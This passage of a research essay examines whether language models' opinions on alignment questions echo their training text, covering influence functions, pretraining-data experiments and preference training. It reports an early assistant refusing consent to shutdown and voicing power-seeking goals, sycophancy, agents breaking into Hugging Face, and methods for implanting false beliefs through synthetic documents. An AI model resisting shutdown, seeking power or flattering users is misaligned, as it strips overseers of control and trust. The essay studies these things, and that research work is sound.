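GPT-4o's answers matched three public corpora, although OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4o's training data. So a model can match a corpus without any sign that that particular corpus shaped it. The policy study has the same problem. The stances in the four pretraining datasets that Ceron and colleagues examined correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. Any corpus that correlates with Dolma 3 at 0.96 must also correlate with OLMo 3's answers at 0.77 or more, even if OLMo 3 wasn't trained on any of it.

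Ceron and colleagues say their correlations don't show that altering the training data would change a model's stance. Experiments that alter the data can test this. The measurements may also be biased because language models rated the stance of the documents. In one study, Llama-3-70B rated the text and also had its own opinions tested. If the rating models' leanings affect how they rate ambiguous documents, and the tested models share those leanings, the text and the answers will look more alike than they are.

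Even proof that the text caused the answers wouldn't show that the model was merely repeating it, since a considered view often matches the prevailing one. The OLMo models were closer to the text than to the public, but this is weak evidence of repetition, because people who write about a Supreme Court case may know more about it than people who answer a survey. A rating from 1 to 5 records which side a document takes but not how good its argument is. One document from the search on a handgun case opens with gun owners' worries about Barack Obama's election and the rush to buy guns that followed.

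Some evidence suggests that the balance of web text doesn't fully determine models' opinions. *MillStone* (2025), a test of models' stances on contested issues, found 12 issues on which models disagreed strongly. For example, Llama 3.1 8B favoured American drone strikes and fighting in hockey, while Grok 3 mini opposed both. If broadly similar web text determined models' opinions, such disagreements should be rare. The disagreements may come from differences in the training data, from post-training, or from how well the models reason.

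Nobody seems to have made this comparison for alignment. A single question, such as whether most evidence of misalignment is role-play, can't produce a correlation, so a study would need several. The 15 statements from CaML's second poll would be enough, though a correlation across them would have to exceed about 0.51 to be significant. Random sampling probably wouldn't find enough relevant text. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents in Ceron and colleagues' samples were politically slanted, and the share that discusses role-playing models must be far smaller. A keyword search would work better, but researchers would still have to decide how much weight to give a large number of forum posts relative to one careful experiment.

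### What an influence function estimates

Training-data attribution starts with a particular answer and estimates which training documents most affected it. Removing a document, retraining the model and comparing the answers would measure that document's effect directly, but repeating this for millions of documents is impractical. Researchers therefore often use influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s, to estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if a document counted for slightly more in training.

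The calculation has four steps:

1. Find which small changes to the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) would make the answer more probable.
2. Find which small changes would make the model better at predicting the document.
3. Scale down the changes from step 2 that would damage the model's predictions on the rest of the training text, since the other documents would resist them.
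4. Compare the results of steps 1 and 3. If they point in the same direction, the document made the answer more likely and gets a positive score. If they point in opposite directions, the score is negative.

In symbols, the influence of a document *z* on an answer is

−∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*)

where *f* is the logarithm of the answer's probability, *L*(*z*) is the model's error in predicting the document, and ∇ stands for the rate of change with respect to each parameter. *H*, called the Hessian, records how sharply the error on the whole training set curves as the parameters change.

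Suppose a toy model has one parameter, the probability that it attributes current misalignment to role-play. Training it on 100 posts, 70 of which make that attribution, sets the parameter to 70%. Adding another post that makes the attribution and retraining raises the figure to 70.3%, while adding one that rejects it instead lowers the figure to 69.3%. The influence formula gives both results to within a hundredth of a percentage point without retraining. The model only echoes its training posts, since every post on the same side moves it by the same amount, however good its argument.

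For a model with 7 billion parameters, *H* would have about 49 quintillion entries, so the calculation has to be approximated for large models. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic made it feasible for models of up to 52 billion parameters. They used a compressed version of *H* that treats the model's layers as independent, ignored the attention layers, which carry information between words, and searched only a fraction of the pretraining text.

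A more basic problem is that the formula assumes training has reached a single best setting of the parameters. Large models have many equally good settings, and developers usually stop training early. In practice, influence functions therefore estimate only how the finished model would change if someone nudged it towards a document while penalising changes to its parameters and its other predictions. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against this nudge, but not against full retraining. If a document mattered because it changed how the model learned everything afterwards, the method would probably miss it.

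### The assistant that refused to be shut down

One answer that Grosse and colleagues traced came from an early Anthropic assistant. A user told it that an experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. It replied, "I do not consent to being shut down", and said that it enjoyed living and learning.

For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential document was a science-fiction passage in which Hal, a ship's computer, tells the crew that he enjoys working with humans and asks why they can't stay. The next most influential was a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert. Another influential text was a dialogue between the body parts of someone with chronic illnesses. These passages share few words with the assistant's reply, but all of them concern carrying on when faced with an ending. For a much smaller, 810-million-parameter model, the top documents only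 shared words with the reply. One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America, and another included the claim that an Israeli government had "no right to continue existing".

In one of two other answers, the assistant planned to make paperclips until resources ran out, and in the other it said it wanted to become superintelligent and acquire power. The training documents ranked as most influential for both answers were almost all articles about catastrophic risk from AI. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the assistant was imitating characters and descriptions from its training text, though at an abstract level, since they found no near-identical sentences.

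This supports the role-play explanation for one assistant in 2023, but provides little evidence about the agents that broke into Hugging Face three years later. It also concerns a model's behavior rather than its opinion on a research question. The assistant produced the replies, but the team calculated influence on the pretrained model, so the calculation could not detect any effect of the assistant's training after pretraining.

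Grosse and colleagues described their evidence that the assistant was not really planning as weak. If it had learned to plan, that ability might have come from small contributions by many documents, none of which would stand out in the ranking. Similarly, a post that states a model's opinion is easy to spot at the top of the list, but the sources of the model's ability to weigh evidence could be spread over millions of pages. Looking only at the top documents may therefore make a considered opinion look more like repetition than it is.

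### Documents that state a fact and documents that show a method

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used the same technique to study whether models look up answers or work them out. The team tested two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical questions on two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or simple equations. The team then ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer.

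For 55% of the factual questions, the 500 documents that most influenced the smaller model included one that stated the answer. For the larger model, the figure was 30%. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. A lack of answers in the sample does not fully explain these lower figures, because a partial search of the 5 million documents found text that stated intermediate steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions but ranked outside the top 500.

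The influential documents for the mathematical questions showed how to do the calculation. For all 20 slope questions, the 100 most influential documents for the larger model included code or formulas for finding a slope. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others, whereas most factual questions drew on largely separate documents. This overlap was mostly absent for control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning. The models also relied less on any single document when reasoning than when answering factual questions.

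Ruis and colleagues describe this as evidence rather than proof. Their 5 million documents were a small sample of the pretraining text, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside that sample, though they consider this unlikely for such elementary sums. Like Grosse and colleagues, they left out the effect of later training, and they tested only mathematical reasoning.

### What to look for in an opinion about role-play

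Suppose a model answers that most current evidence of misalignment is role-play, and its developer ranks the training documents by their influence on that answer. If the model is repeating a position from its training text, the top documents should be posts that state that position, just as the top documents for a question about Everest's height should be pages that give the height. Those posts should have little influence on the model's answers to other research questions.

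If the model worked out its answer, the ranking should include documents on how to tell rival explanations apart. A good sign would be an article on psychology experiments whose participants guess what the researcher wants and behave accordingly. Such an article might never mention AI, but it describes a problem that researchers have to rule out in a staged blackmail test. It should also influence the model's answers about other experiments with the same weakness.

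Opinions are harder to trace than calculations, however. A page can show how to find a slope without answering any particular question, but a post about the blackmail experiments usually contains both an argument and a conclusion. We can't tell from a high score for the whole post which of them mattered. Grosse and colleagues' method can divide a score among the words of a document, and they suggest editing influential documents and recalculating the scores. A developer could delete the post's conclusion and keep its argument, then do the reverse. If only the conclusion affected the score, the model would look more like it was repeating the post's opinion.

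Word order could distort this test's results. Grosse and colleagues found that a document has a strong influence only when the phrases related to the question come before those related to the answer. For example, the text "The first US president was George Washington" helps a model complete that sentence, but "George Washington was the first US president" has little effect. The test might therefore underrate the influence of a post that states its verdict before its reasons if the model's answer gives the reasons first.

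A pattern of shared methods could also be misleading. The method a model learned from thousands of essays may be how to write a persuasive paragraph, with a concession in the middle and a firm ending. That method would show up across many questions, as the slope formulas did, but it would not make the opinion depend on the evidence. This matters less in mathematics, where a wrong method usually gives a wrong answer.

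### How far the newer methods get

It isn't clear whether influence scores are accurate enough to trace a model's opinions to its training text. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested them on several tasks and found that they did poorly in most settings. They blame the approximations, uncertainty about whether training had converged, and the definition of influence itself, since a change in a model's parameters needn't produce a matching change in its behaviour. Ruis and colleagues, however, found that a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell significantly more when they removed the highest-scoring documents from its fine-tuning data and retrained it than when they removed the same number at random. Influence scores may therefore work in some settings and fail in others, and nobody has shown that they work for opinions.

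Some recent work traces a model's general disposition, rather than a single answer, to its training data. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) first describes a model's decisions as a readable rule, then estimates how each training example affected the parts of that rule. In its experiments on safety behaviour, retraining without examples that mainly affected the wrong part of the rule improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. A similar rule for the role-playing question might show whether a model's answer depends on how an experiment was run or on how many people endorse its conclusion. That is closer to what an overseer wants to know than a list of documents.

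*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, through the stages of training. The researchers find a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates sycophantic answers from others, and check that strengthening or weakening it changes the behaviour. They then measure how strongly the data from each training stage activates the pattern. They caution that these measurements alone don't establish causes. Researchers could in principle use the same method to look for a leaning towards the role-play explanation, but a well-argued post and a slogan might activate the pattern equally.

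*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution's distinctive contribution can be explanation, and that researchers should judge attribution by how well it informs decisions about pretraining. A developer deciding whether to include a forum's archive might want to know how much its models' opinions on alignment depend on that forum. Outsiders can't investigate this for the most capable models, because their developers keep the training text private. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) addresses the general problem of restricted access.

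When a model's training text is public, researchers can use simple tools to search it for passages that match the model's output. OLMoTrace finds word-for-word matches in OLMo's training data, and Ceron and colleagues mention a similar tool for BLOOM that also finds approximate matches. These tools are good at catching copied sentences, but they can miss an opinion that a model repeats in its own words. A match on a stock phrase such as "stable goals" also doesn't show where the opinion came from.

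Some of what shapes a model's opinions may not be in any published corpus. In online reinforcement learning, a model produces answers during training and learns from the rewards they receive. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) examines the limits of attribution in this setting. If a model came to favour the role-play explanation because graders kept rewarding answers that mentioned it, the most influential documents would be the model's own earlier answers. A developer could trace the opinion to those answers only if it had kept them and their rewards.

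## Experiments that change the training text

Researchers can test whether training text causes a model's opinions by training several models on texts that differ in only one part and comparing their answers. The experiments so far mostly concern how a model acts or which facts it accepts. None seems to have changed the arguments about an open research question, so they bear on opinions about alignment research only by analogy.

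### Stories about AI

Language models learn from a great deal of writing in which AIs lie, seize power or resist being switched off. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such writing makes models more likely to choose harmful actions. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were general web text. The last 50 billion, a stage called midtraining, included longer and higher-quality documents.

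The unfiltered version was trained on this text unchanged. For the filtered version, the team used a blocklist to remove material about AI and about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000. It caught 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, which the team replaced with repeats of other documents. The remaining two versions were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents written by language models, which made up about 1% of the total. The misalignment version's documents showed AIs choosing harmful or deceptive actions, and the alignment version's showed AIs choosing well in the same situations.

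The team then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one dilemma, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The misaligned action is always tempting because it would help an agent achieve almost any goal (instrumental convergence).

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from published material on AI safety. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, the team generated about 2,800 documents of each kind, describing AIs in similar scenarios. It generated none for the 1,503 questions based on textbooks, so those questions show whether an effect spreads beyond the situations in the synthetic documents. Before any post-training, the models chose the misaligned action this often:

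| Version | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment documents added | 9% | 6% |

Each training run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, which was too much for the team to repeat the runs with different random starting points. The six-point rise in the misalignment version could therefore be partly chance, especially as it disappears on the textbook questions. Chance is much less likely to explain the 36-point fall, which is almost as large on questions with no matching documents. The alignment version could also still follow the questions, since after post-training its average score on seven tests of general ability was only about four percentage points below the unfiltered version's.

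### Why a few documents outweighed filtering

The filter removed roughly nine times as much text as the team added to the alignment version, yet it lowered the misaligned share by only 14 points on the article questions. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the added documents show an AI considering the misaligned action and deciding against it. The filtered model's training text contained hardly any examples of AIs, good or bad, in such situations, so the model had little basis for answering what an AI would do.

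The added alignment documents were also much better targeted than the filter. Each dealt with a dilemma like those in the test, whereas a blocklist that catches a tenth of the web must remove a lot of text unrelated to shutdown or deception. Combining filtering with the added documents gave about the same result as the documents alone. Ordinary writing about AI seems to have mattered little once the model had thousands of relevant examples.

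These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's choices simply reflect how common each position is in its training text. Suppose a model chose the misaligned action exactly as often as the AIs in the relevant documents did. The unfiltered text would then contain 45 misaligned choices in every 100. To lower the share to 9%, the team would have had to add 400 aligned choices for every 100 already there, making 45 in 500. Adding 400 misaligned choices instead would have raised the share to 445 in 500, or 89%. The team added almost equal numbers of documents in the two cases, but the model given the misalignment documents chose the misaligned action only 51% of the time.

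The same calculation applies to a model that always picks the more common choice, provided the majorities on the two sides are similar in size. The alignment documents reversed four-fifths of the misaligned answers (36 of 45). If the misalignment documents had reversed four-fifths of the aligned answers, the total would again have been 89%.

It isn't clear why the two kinds of document had such unequal effects. The model may have learned what an AI assistant is like from the alignment documents, but taken the misalignment documents to be about some other sort of AI. That would fit the textbook results, where only the alignment documents made a difference.

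The timing of the documents also mattered. The team trained further versions on the synthetic documents only in midtraining, or only in a short extra stage afterwards. These versions received about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as the ones trained on the documents throughout, but before post-training their answers moved further in both directions. A model's view on role-playing might likewise depend more on a few late documents about the blackmail experiments than on years of general writing about AI.

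None of this shows that the models weighed the arguments. The synthetic documents gave reasons for the AIs' choices, but the team did not vary the reasons separately from the choices. Documents with the same choices but worse reasoning might have worked just as well.

### What survived post-training

The pretraining text still made a large difference after all four versions went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered version chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the alignment version.

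After post-training, the misalignment version chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that many clear examples of bad behaviour early in training may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. The alignment version got slightly worse during post-training. They attribute this to the safety examples, which dealt mainly with toxic or dangerous requests from users rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI. So the influence of pretraining can last, but nobody can predict its final direction from the pretraining text alone.

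Their post-training was also simpler than what leading companies do. For instance, it included no reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The models were far less capable than the best ones, and it is unclear how much of the effect would remain in a frontier model.

A more basic limit is that choosing an action for an assistant differs from judging a research question. Tice and colleagues describe their test as a measure of how a model predicts an "AI assistant" character will behave. A reader can predict that the villain of a novel will lie without holding any opinion about lying. To judge whether most evidence of misalignment is role-play, a model would have to compare experiments and decide which explanation fits them best, and the dilemmas in this test don't require that.

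Either side of the role-playing question could reasonably cite this experiment. The results support the sceptics' idea that a model's misbehaviour can come from descriptions of AI in its training text. But a tendency that appears across thousands of different dilemmas and survives further training is more than a response "cued by the setup", in CaML's phrase.

### Implanting a false belief

Other experiments come closer to testing opinions, because they change what a model states as fact. They usually use synthetic-document finetuning. Researchers invent a claim and write a detailed description of a world in which it is true. A language model then plans, drafts and revises many kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as news stories, academic papers and textbook chapters. The researchers then train an existing model to predict these documents, just as it learned to predict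 web text in pretraining.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to implant 24 false claims, mostly one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim they used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages so that the model wouldn't bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. Some claims were plausible reports of recent events, and others were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One in between was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).

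To test whether the model merely repeated a claim or treated it as knowledge, the researchers first gave it tasks that never mentioned the claim. They asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Answers to such tasks usually reflected the implanted claims. The false law of gravity even affected estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

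Next they challenged the model by telling it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns. Most of the beliefs held up, except for the absurd ones, and the model often defended them with details from the synthetic documents. When the team put a claim in the model's prompt instead of training on it, the model used the claim in its reasoning but often dropped it when challenged.

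*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a method between the two, in which researchers train a model on a few hundred documents per claim with the claim stated in the prompt. These beliefs were stronger than those from a prompt alone, but the model dropped them too when someone pushed back over several turns.

For the last test, Slocum and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and predict whether it represents a statement as true. These probes generally classed the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter set of probes, trained on a smaller model specifically to detect implanted falsehoods, identified most of them but missed the most plausible ones, including every claim about events after the model's original training data ended. Even when a probe detects an implanted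 falsehood, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it, since the probe may be detecting some quirk of synthetic writing.

By these measures, the cake model's belief is fairly deep. It is also an echo, because it would have followed the documents whatever the right temperature was. If an overseer questions a model about role-playing and gets a firm, detailed defence that survives several rounds of objections, the overseer has learned that the opinion is well embedded. This doesn't show whether the opinion is an echo, because the cake model would have done equally well. The cake model's firmness even suggests that its view was not considered, since a model with a considered view should have changed its mind when Claude presented sound objections.

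The team implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering. Having it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens while looking for contradictions in its knowledge made almost no difference to its answers. An implanted falsehood can therefore be as stable as the estimates from Kauk's models, so the stability of those estimates is no sign that they were sound.

Claims were harder to implant, however, when the original model assigned them a low probability, and these probabilities accounted for around 60% of the variation in success on most measures. Existing knowledge can therefore protect a model from false documents. That protection is probably weak for open questions in alignment, since there is little settled knowledge for a mistaken answer to contradict. But Slocum and colleagues implanted isolated facts, and they warn that larger, connected systems of belief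 may behave differently. An opinion on role-playing, for example, depends on views about several experiments, what goals are, and how training works.

The team also tested different numbers of documents. Claims rarely took hold with 500 documents and usually began to somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000. The absurd claims continued to take hold more firmly with more documents. Making the documents more varied while keeping the total at 40,000 barely changed the model's answers to direct questions, but the model applied the claim much more widely in related reasoning. Thousands of posts that all make the same point could therefore be enough to teach a model to state an opinion, even if it rarely uses that opinion when planning an experiment.

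### Which sources a model learns to trust

Language models can learn to give more weight to sources that have been right more often, without being told to, much as a careful reader of a disputed literature does. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) showed this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and a made-up code for famous people.

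The researchers replaced each person's name with a random string, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. The training text contained definitions, which said whom a string stood for, and questions with answers, such as that xyz was a queen. Every definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did. The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new strings, with no questions about those strings.

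Afterwards the model answered questions better when they were about people whose definitions had carried the reliable tag. Both tags had appeared equally often at each stage, so document counts can't explain the difference. The effect was small, but it held up across 20 runs. It first became noticeable at around one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models.

In a variation on the experiment, the tag was right only some of the time. When it was right half the time, the model ignored it. When it was right 95% of the time, the model relied more on a false definition with the trusted tag than on a true one with the distrusted tag. The training text included questions and answers that showed which definition was true, so a tag's record of accuracy can apparently outweigh direct evidence.

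The team doesn't have a full explanation. Part of it may be that the first stage leaves the model in a state where learning a trusted definition also improves its answers to the related questions. The researchers checked this by comparing the directions of the parameter changes, much as influence functions do, and found that the changes lined up better for definitions with the reliable tag. It remains puzzling that, when asked directly whom a string stood for, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one. The researchers found the expected order when they trained on all the data at once.

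This counts against the view that only frequency matters, but "reliable" here means only that the tagged statements agreed with the rest of the training text, which may be false. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misunderstandings or conspiracy theories could gain credibility in this way, because many other documents seem to support them.

In *Formality is Favored* (2024), Li, Cao and colleagues varied the size of that support. They invented 1,000 people and gave them conflicting biographies attributed to two groups of fictional newspapers. For some people, extra documents backed one group's account or the other's. For the rest, each group had only one document. When the extra documents split evenly, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model showed almost no preference between the groups. When most of them backed one group, the model also tended to favour that group's account of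 the people whose two accounts had equal support.

A prevailing view in the training text could spread in the same way to questions that few people have written about. If a forum's posts usually agree with the rest of the text, a model may give extra weight to its posts about a new blackmail experiment. The model would give less weight to claims by a researcher who has often disagreed with the majority, even if later experiments had proved the researcher right, unless enough of the training text reported those results.

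Style also affected which of two conflicting texts the model preferred. It chose a newspaper-style version over a novel-style one in 64% of tests, and over one written like a social media post in 61%. It preferred correct spelling to bad spelling in 60%. Li and colleagues think models pick up these preferences because formal, carefully written texts tend to agree with other texts. Much of the debate about alignment takes place in informal posts, so arguments made there could be at a small disadvantage to those in newspaper articles.

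Slocum and colleagues found much less sensitivity to sources. Rewriting their synthetic documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none made no clear difference to the model's beliefs. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the beliefs somewhat on a few tests. The studies are compatible because all of Slocum's documents for a claim agreed with one another, so the model never had to choose between conflicting sources. The invented institutions also had no track record for the model to learn from.

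### Both sides of a dispute

No published experiment seems to have varied how many training documents support each side of a disputed research question. In the nearest recent work, *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution half the total probability.

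When the errors were random, the largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, favored the correct solution at 59%. The smaller ones showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one false rule, the correct solution's share ranged from 44% to 49%, with no advantage at any model size, though it did have a slight advantage over one false rule that was constructed differently. In another test, on models of up to 3 billion parameters, the correct share fell from about 55% to 43% when the choice of wrong answer followed a pattern the models could learn.

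So these models partly filtered out unrelated errors, but mostly failed to filter out errors that were consistent with each other. A mistaken school of thought is more like a false rule than a set of random errors. If everyone who holds the role-play explanation applies the same reasoning to each new experiment, their writing will be easy for a model to predict, whether or not the reasoning is sound. Critics who each raise a different objection may look more like noise, even if several of them are right. This is only an analogy, since a wrong sum is very different from a bad argument.

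Krestnikov also found a flaw in the usual way of measuring such preferences, which could affect surveys of models' opinions. Researchers often compare the correct answer with a single wrong one. This can make a model that merely copies frequencies seem to prefer the correct answer. If half the answers in the training text are correct and the rest are split equally among four wrong ones, such a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong one 12.5%, so the correct answer is more probable in every comparison. By this measure, the 86-million-parameter model preferred the correct solution 87% of the time, which looks far more impressive than 59%.

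The same could happen with opinions. Half of the training text might favour role-play as the explanation, while the other half is divided among scheming, reward-seeking and goals that training produced by accident. A model that copied these frequencies would call role-play by far the most likely explanation, although only half of the text favoured it.

Some evidence on how the number of documents supporting a claim affects a model's answer comes from documents in the prompt. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave models one document for a claim and one against it, then added more documents on one side. Repeating a document still moved the answer, though less than when there was no opposing document. The effect of adding paraphrases weakened sooner than the effect of adding documents with different content. The models thus partly discounted repetition, as Goldman would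 recommend for the guru's followers. But documents near the beginning of the prompt had a disproportionate influence. A model that can compare two documents in its prompt also may not compare texts that appeared millions of documents apart in its training.

These experiments show that training text can cause a model's stated views, and that the content of the text, its timing and its source's record matter as well as how often a view appears. None of them tests a popular position with weak arguments against an unpopular one with strong arguments, which would best show whether a model is repeating a common view or weighing the arguments. Larger models also favoured correct solutions, reliable sources and newspaper style more strongly, so a frontier model may be more selective about its training text than any model in these studies. Greater selectivity would help with alignment questions only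 if the features a model learns to favour tend to accompany good arguments.

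## How post-training changes the opinions a model states

A pretrained model can continue an essay on either side of the role-playing question, depending on how the essay begins. Post-training affects whether the assistant takes a side when asked, and which one. Comparing models before and after post-training gives some idea of how much it contributes to a stated opinion.

### Whose opinions tuned models give

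The best-known early comparison, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Some of the models had only been pretrained, while others had also been trained on human feedback. The team recorded the probability each model gave to each option. For example, when asked to answer as a Democrat how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave about 55% to "a great deal", 45% to "a fair amount", and almost nothing to the other two options.

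They then compared these percentages with the public's answers. The score for a question with *N* options is

1 − *W*/(*N* − 1)

where *W*, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average number of steps along the scale that would turn one set of answers into the other. A perfect match scores 1. Suppose 40% of people choose the first of four options, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth. A model that always picks the first option has a *W* of 1, since 30% of its answers have to move one step, 20% two steps and 10% three. Its score is 0.67.

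All 60 demographic groups in the study had opinions closer to the general public's than any of the models did. On most topics, the models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree on climate change. Models with human-feedback training matched the public less well than models without it, and their opinions were closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. Text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group brought its opinions only a little closer to that group's.

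The tuned models could have scored lower while still repeating a prevailing view, because the measure penalises a model for giving the same answer too consistently as well as for disagreeing with people. In the four-option example, a model that chooses at random scores 0.83, which is better than a model that always gives the most popular answer. A model that turned every narrow majority into near-certainty would score badly even though it followed the majority on every question. Santurkar and colleagues describe the newest tuned models as tending to express only the dominant viewpoint of certain groups.

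Anthropic's models in 2022 reportedly claimed that AI was not an existential threat to humanity. By 2026, the typical model in Kauk's study put the risk at 10%. Models' stated opinions about AI risk have therefore changed a good deal in a few years, but it isn't clear whether the cause was new training text, different post-training or better reasoning.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found even more uniform answers on prompts for which a model should choose each option equally often. The models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls, and on some prompts they favoured it by over a million to one. They could still describe the correct distribution when asked. The paper attributes the problem to post-training.

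Not every oddity in a finished model comes from post-training. In *Tastes without distinction* (2026), models standing in for survey respondents reported liking far more kinds of music than real people do. OpenAI's model overstated the share of people who like folk music by 64 percentage points. Training assistants to be agreeable might explain this, but the study didn't compare the models with their pretrained versions.

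### Why preference training narrows answers

In preference training, people compare a model's answers, and the developer fits a reward, *r*, to their choices. The developer then trains the model to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting point. The usual objective is to maximise

E[*r*(*y*)] − *β* · KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀)

where *y* is an answer to a given prompt, *π* gives the new model's probabilities, and *π*₀ gives those of the pretrained model. E is the average over the new model's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two sets of probabilities are apart, and *β* sets the penalty for moving. The solution is

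*π*(*y*) ∝ *π*₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*)

This is because the objective equals a constant minus *β* times the divergence between *π* and this distribution. The objective is therefore highest when the two are the same and the divergence is zero. Each answer's new probability is its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 100%.

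The formula doesn't favour familiar answers unless the raters do. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters do have this bias. They treat the reward as the answer's true quality, *q*, plus a bonus for typical text, *α* log *π*₀(*y*). (They also include a noise term, which cancels out.) Substituting this into the solution gives

*π*(*y*) ∝ *π*₀(*y*)^*γ* · exp(*q*(*y*)/*β*), with *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*

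If raters prefer typical text at all, the exponent *γ* is greater than 1. Raising probabilities to a power greater than 1 and rescaling them makes the large ones larger and the small ones smaller. When several answers are equally good, the model is most likely to give the most familiar one.

Suppose a pretrained model gives three answers to the role-playing question with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and raters consider all three equally good apart from their familiarity. The probabilities after preference training (again with invented figures) would be:

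| *γ* | Mostly role-play | Mostly not role-play | Too early to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no preference for typical text) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 4 | 86.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% |
| 7 | 97.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% |

The model's answers go from divided to nearly unanimous, although nobody has produced a new argument. A better argument could still win, because quality also counts. But for a given *β*, the extra quality the second answer needs to become as likely as the first is proportional to *γ*, so it needs four times as much at *γ* = 4 as it would without the bias.

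The bonus applies to particular pieces of text, whereas the example treats each position as a single answer. Suppose the role-play position's 50% is split evenly among five wordings, while the other two positions each have one standard wording. At *γ* = 4, the role-play position falls to about 5% and "mostly not role-play" rises to 79%. Preference training may therefore favour the position with the most standardised phrasing over the most popular position. This could matter in alignment, where a few prolific writers supply much of the vocabulary.

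A model can give uniform answers without merely repeating its training text. If raters had no preference for familiar text but one answer was better, a small *β* would also make the model give that answer almost every time. A model that had weighed the arguments and reached a firm conclusion would be just as consistent.

### How strong the preference is, and how far prompting can undo it

Zhang and colleagues measured the preference for typical text using HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness separately. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, then checked how probable each answer was under a pretrained model. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that the more probable answers tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. The estimate of *α*, the strength of this preference, was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one pretrained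 model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. This fits older findings in psychology that people like what they have seen before and tend to judge easily read text as more truthful.

These estimates can't go directly into the formula for *γ*, because they depend on the rating scale and on probabilities averaged per token, and because developers choose different values of *β*. Two equally correct answers may also differ in quality, since a clearly written answer can be both more probable and more helpful. Finally, the ratings are for ordinary assistant answers, so it is uncertain how strongly raters would favour a familiar position on alignment over an unfamiliar one.

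Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to ask the model for several answers at once, with a probability for each. A model that tells the same coffee joke five times will usually produce five different jokes when asked for five jokes with their probabilities. The most typical answer to that request is a varied set, so a model trained to favor typical answers can still show some of the variety it learned in pretraining. In creative writing, this method produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests, and it recovered about two-thirds of the pretrained model's diversity. Larger models benefited more than smaller ones.

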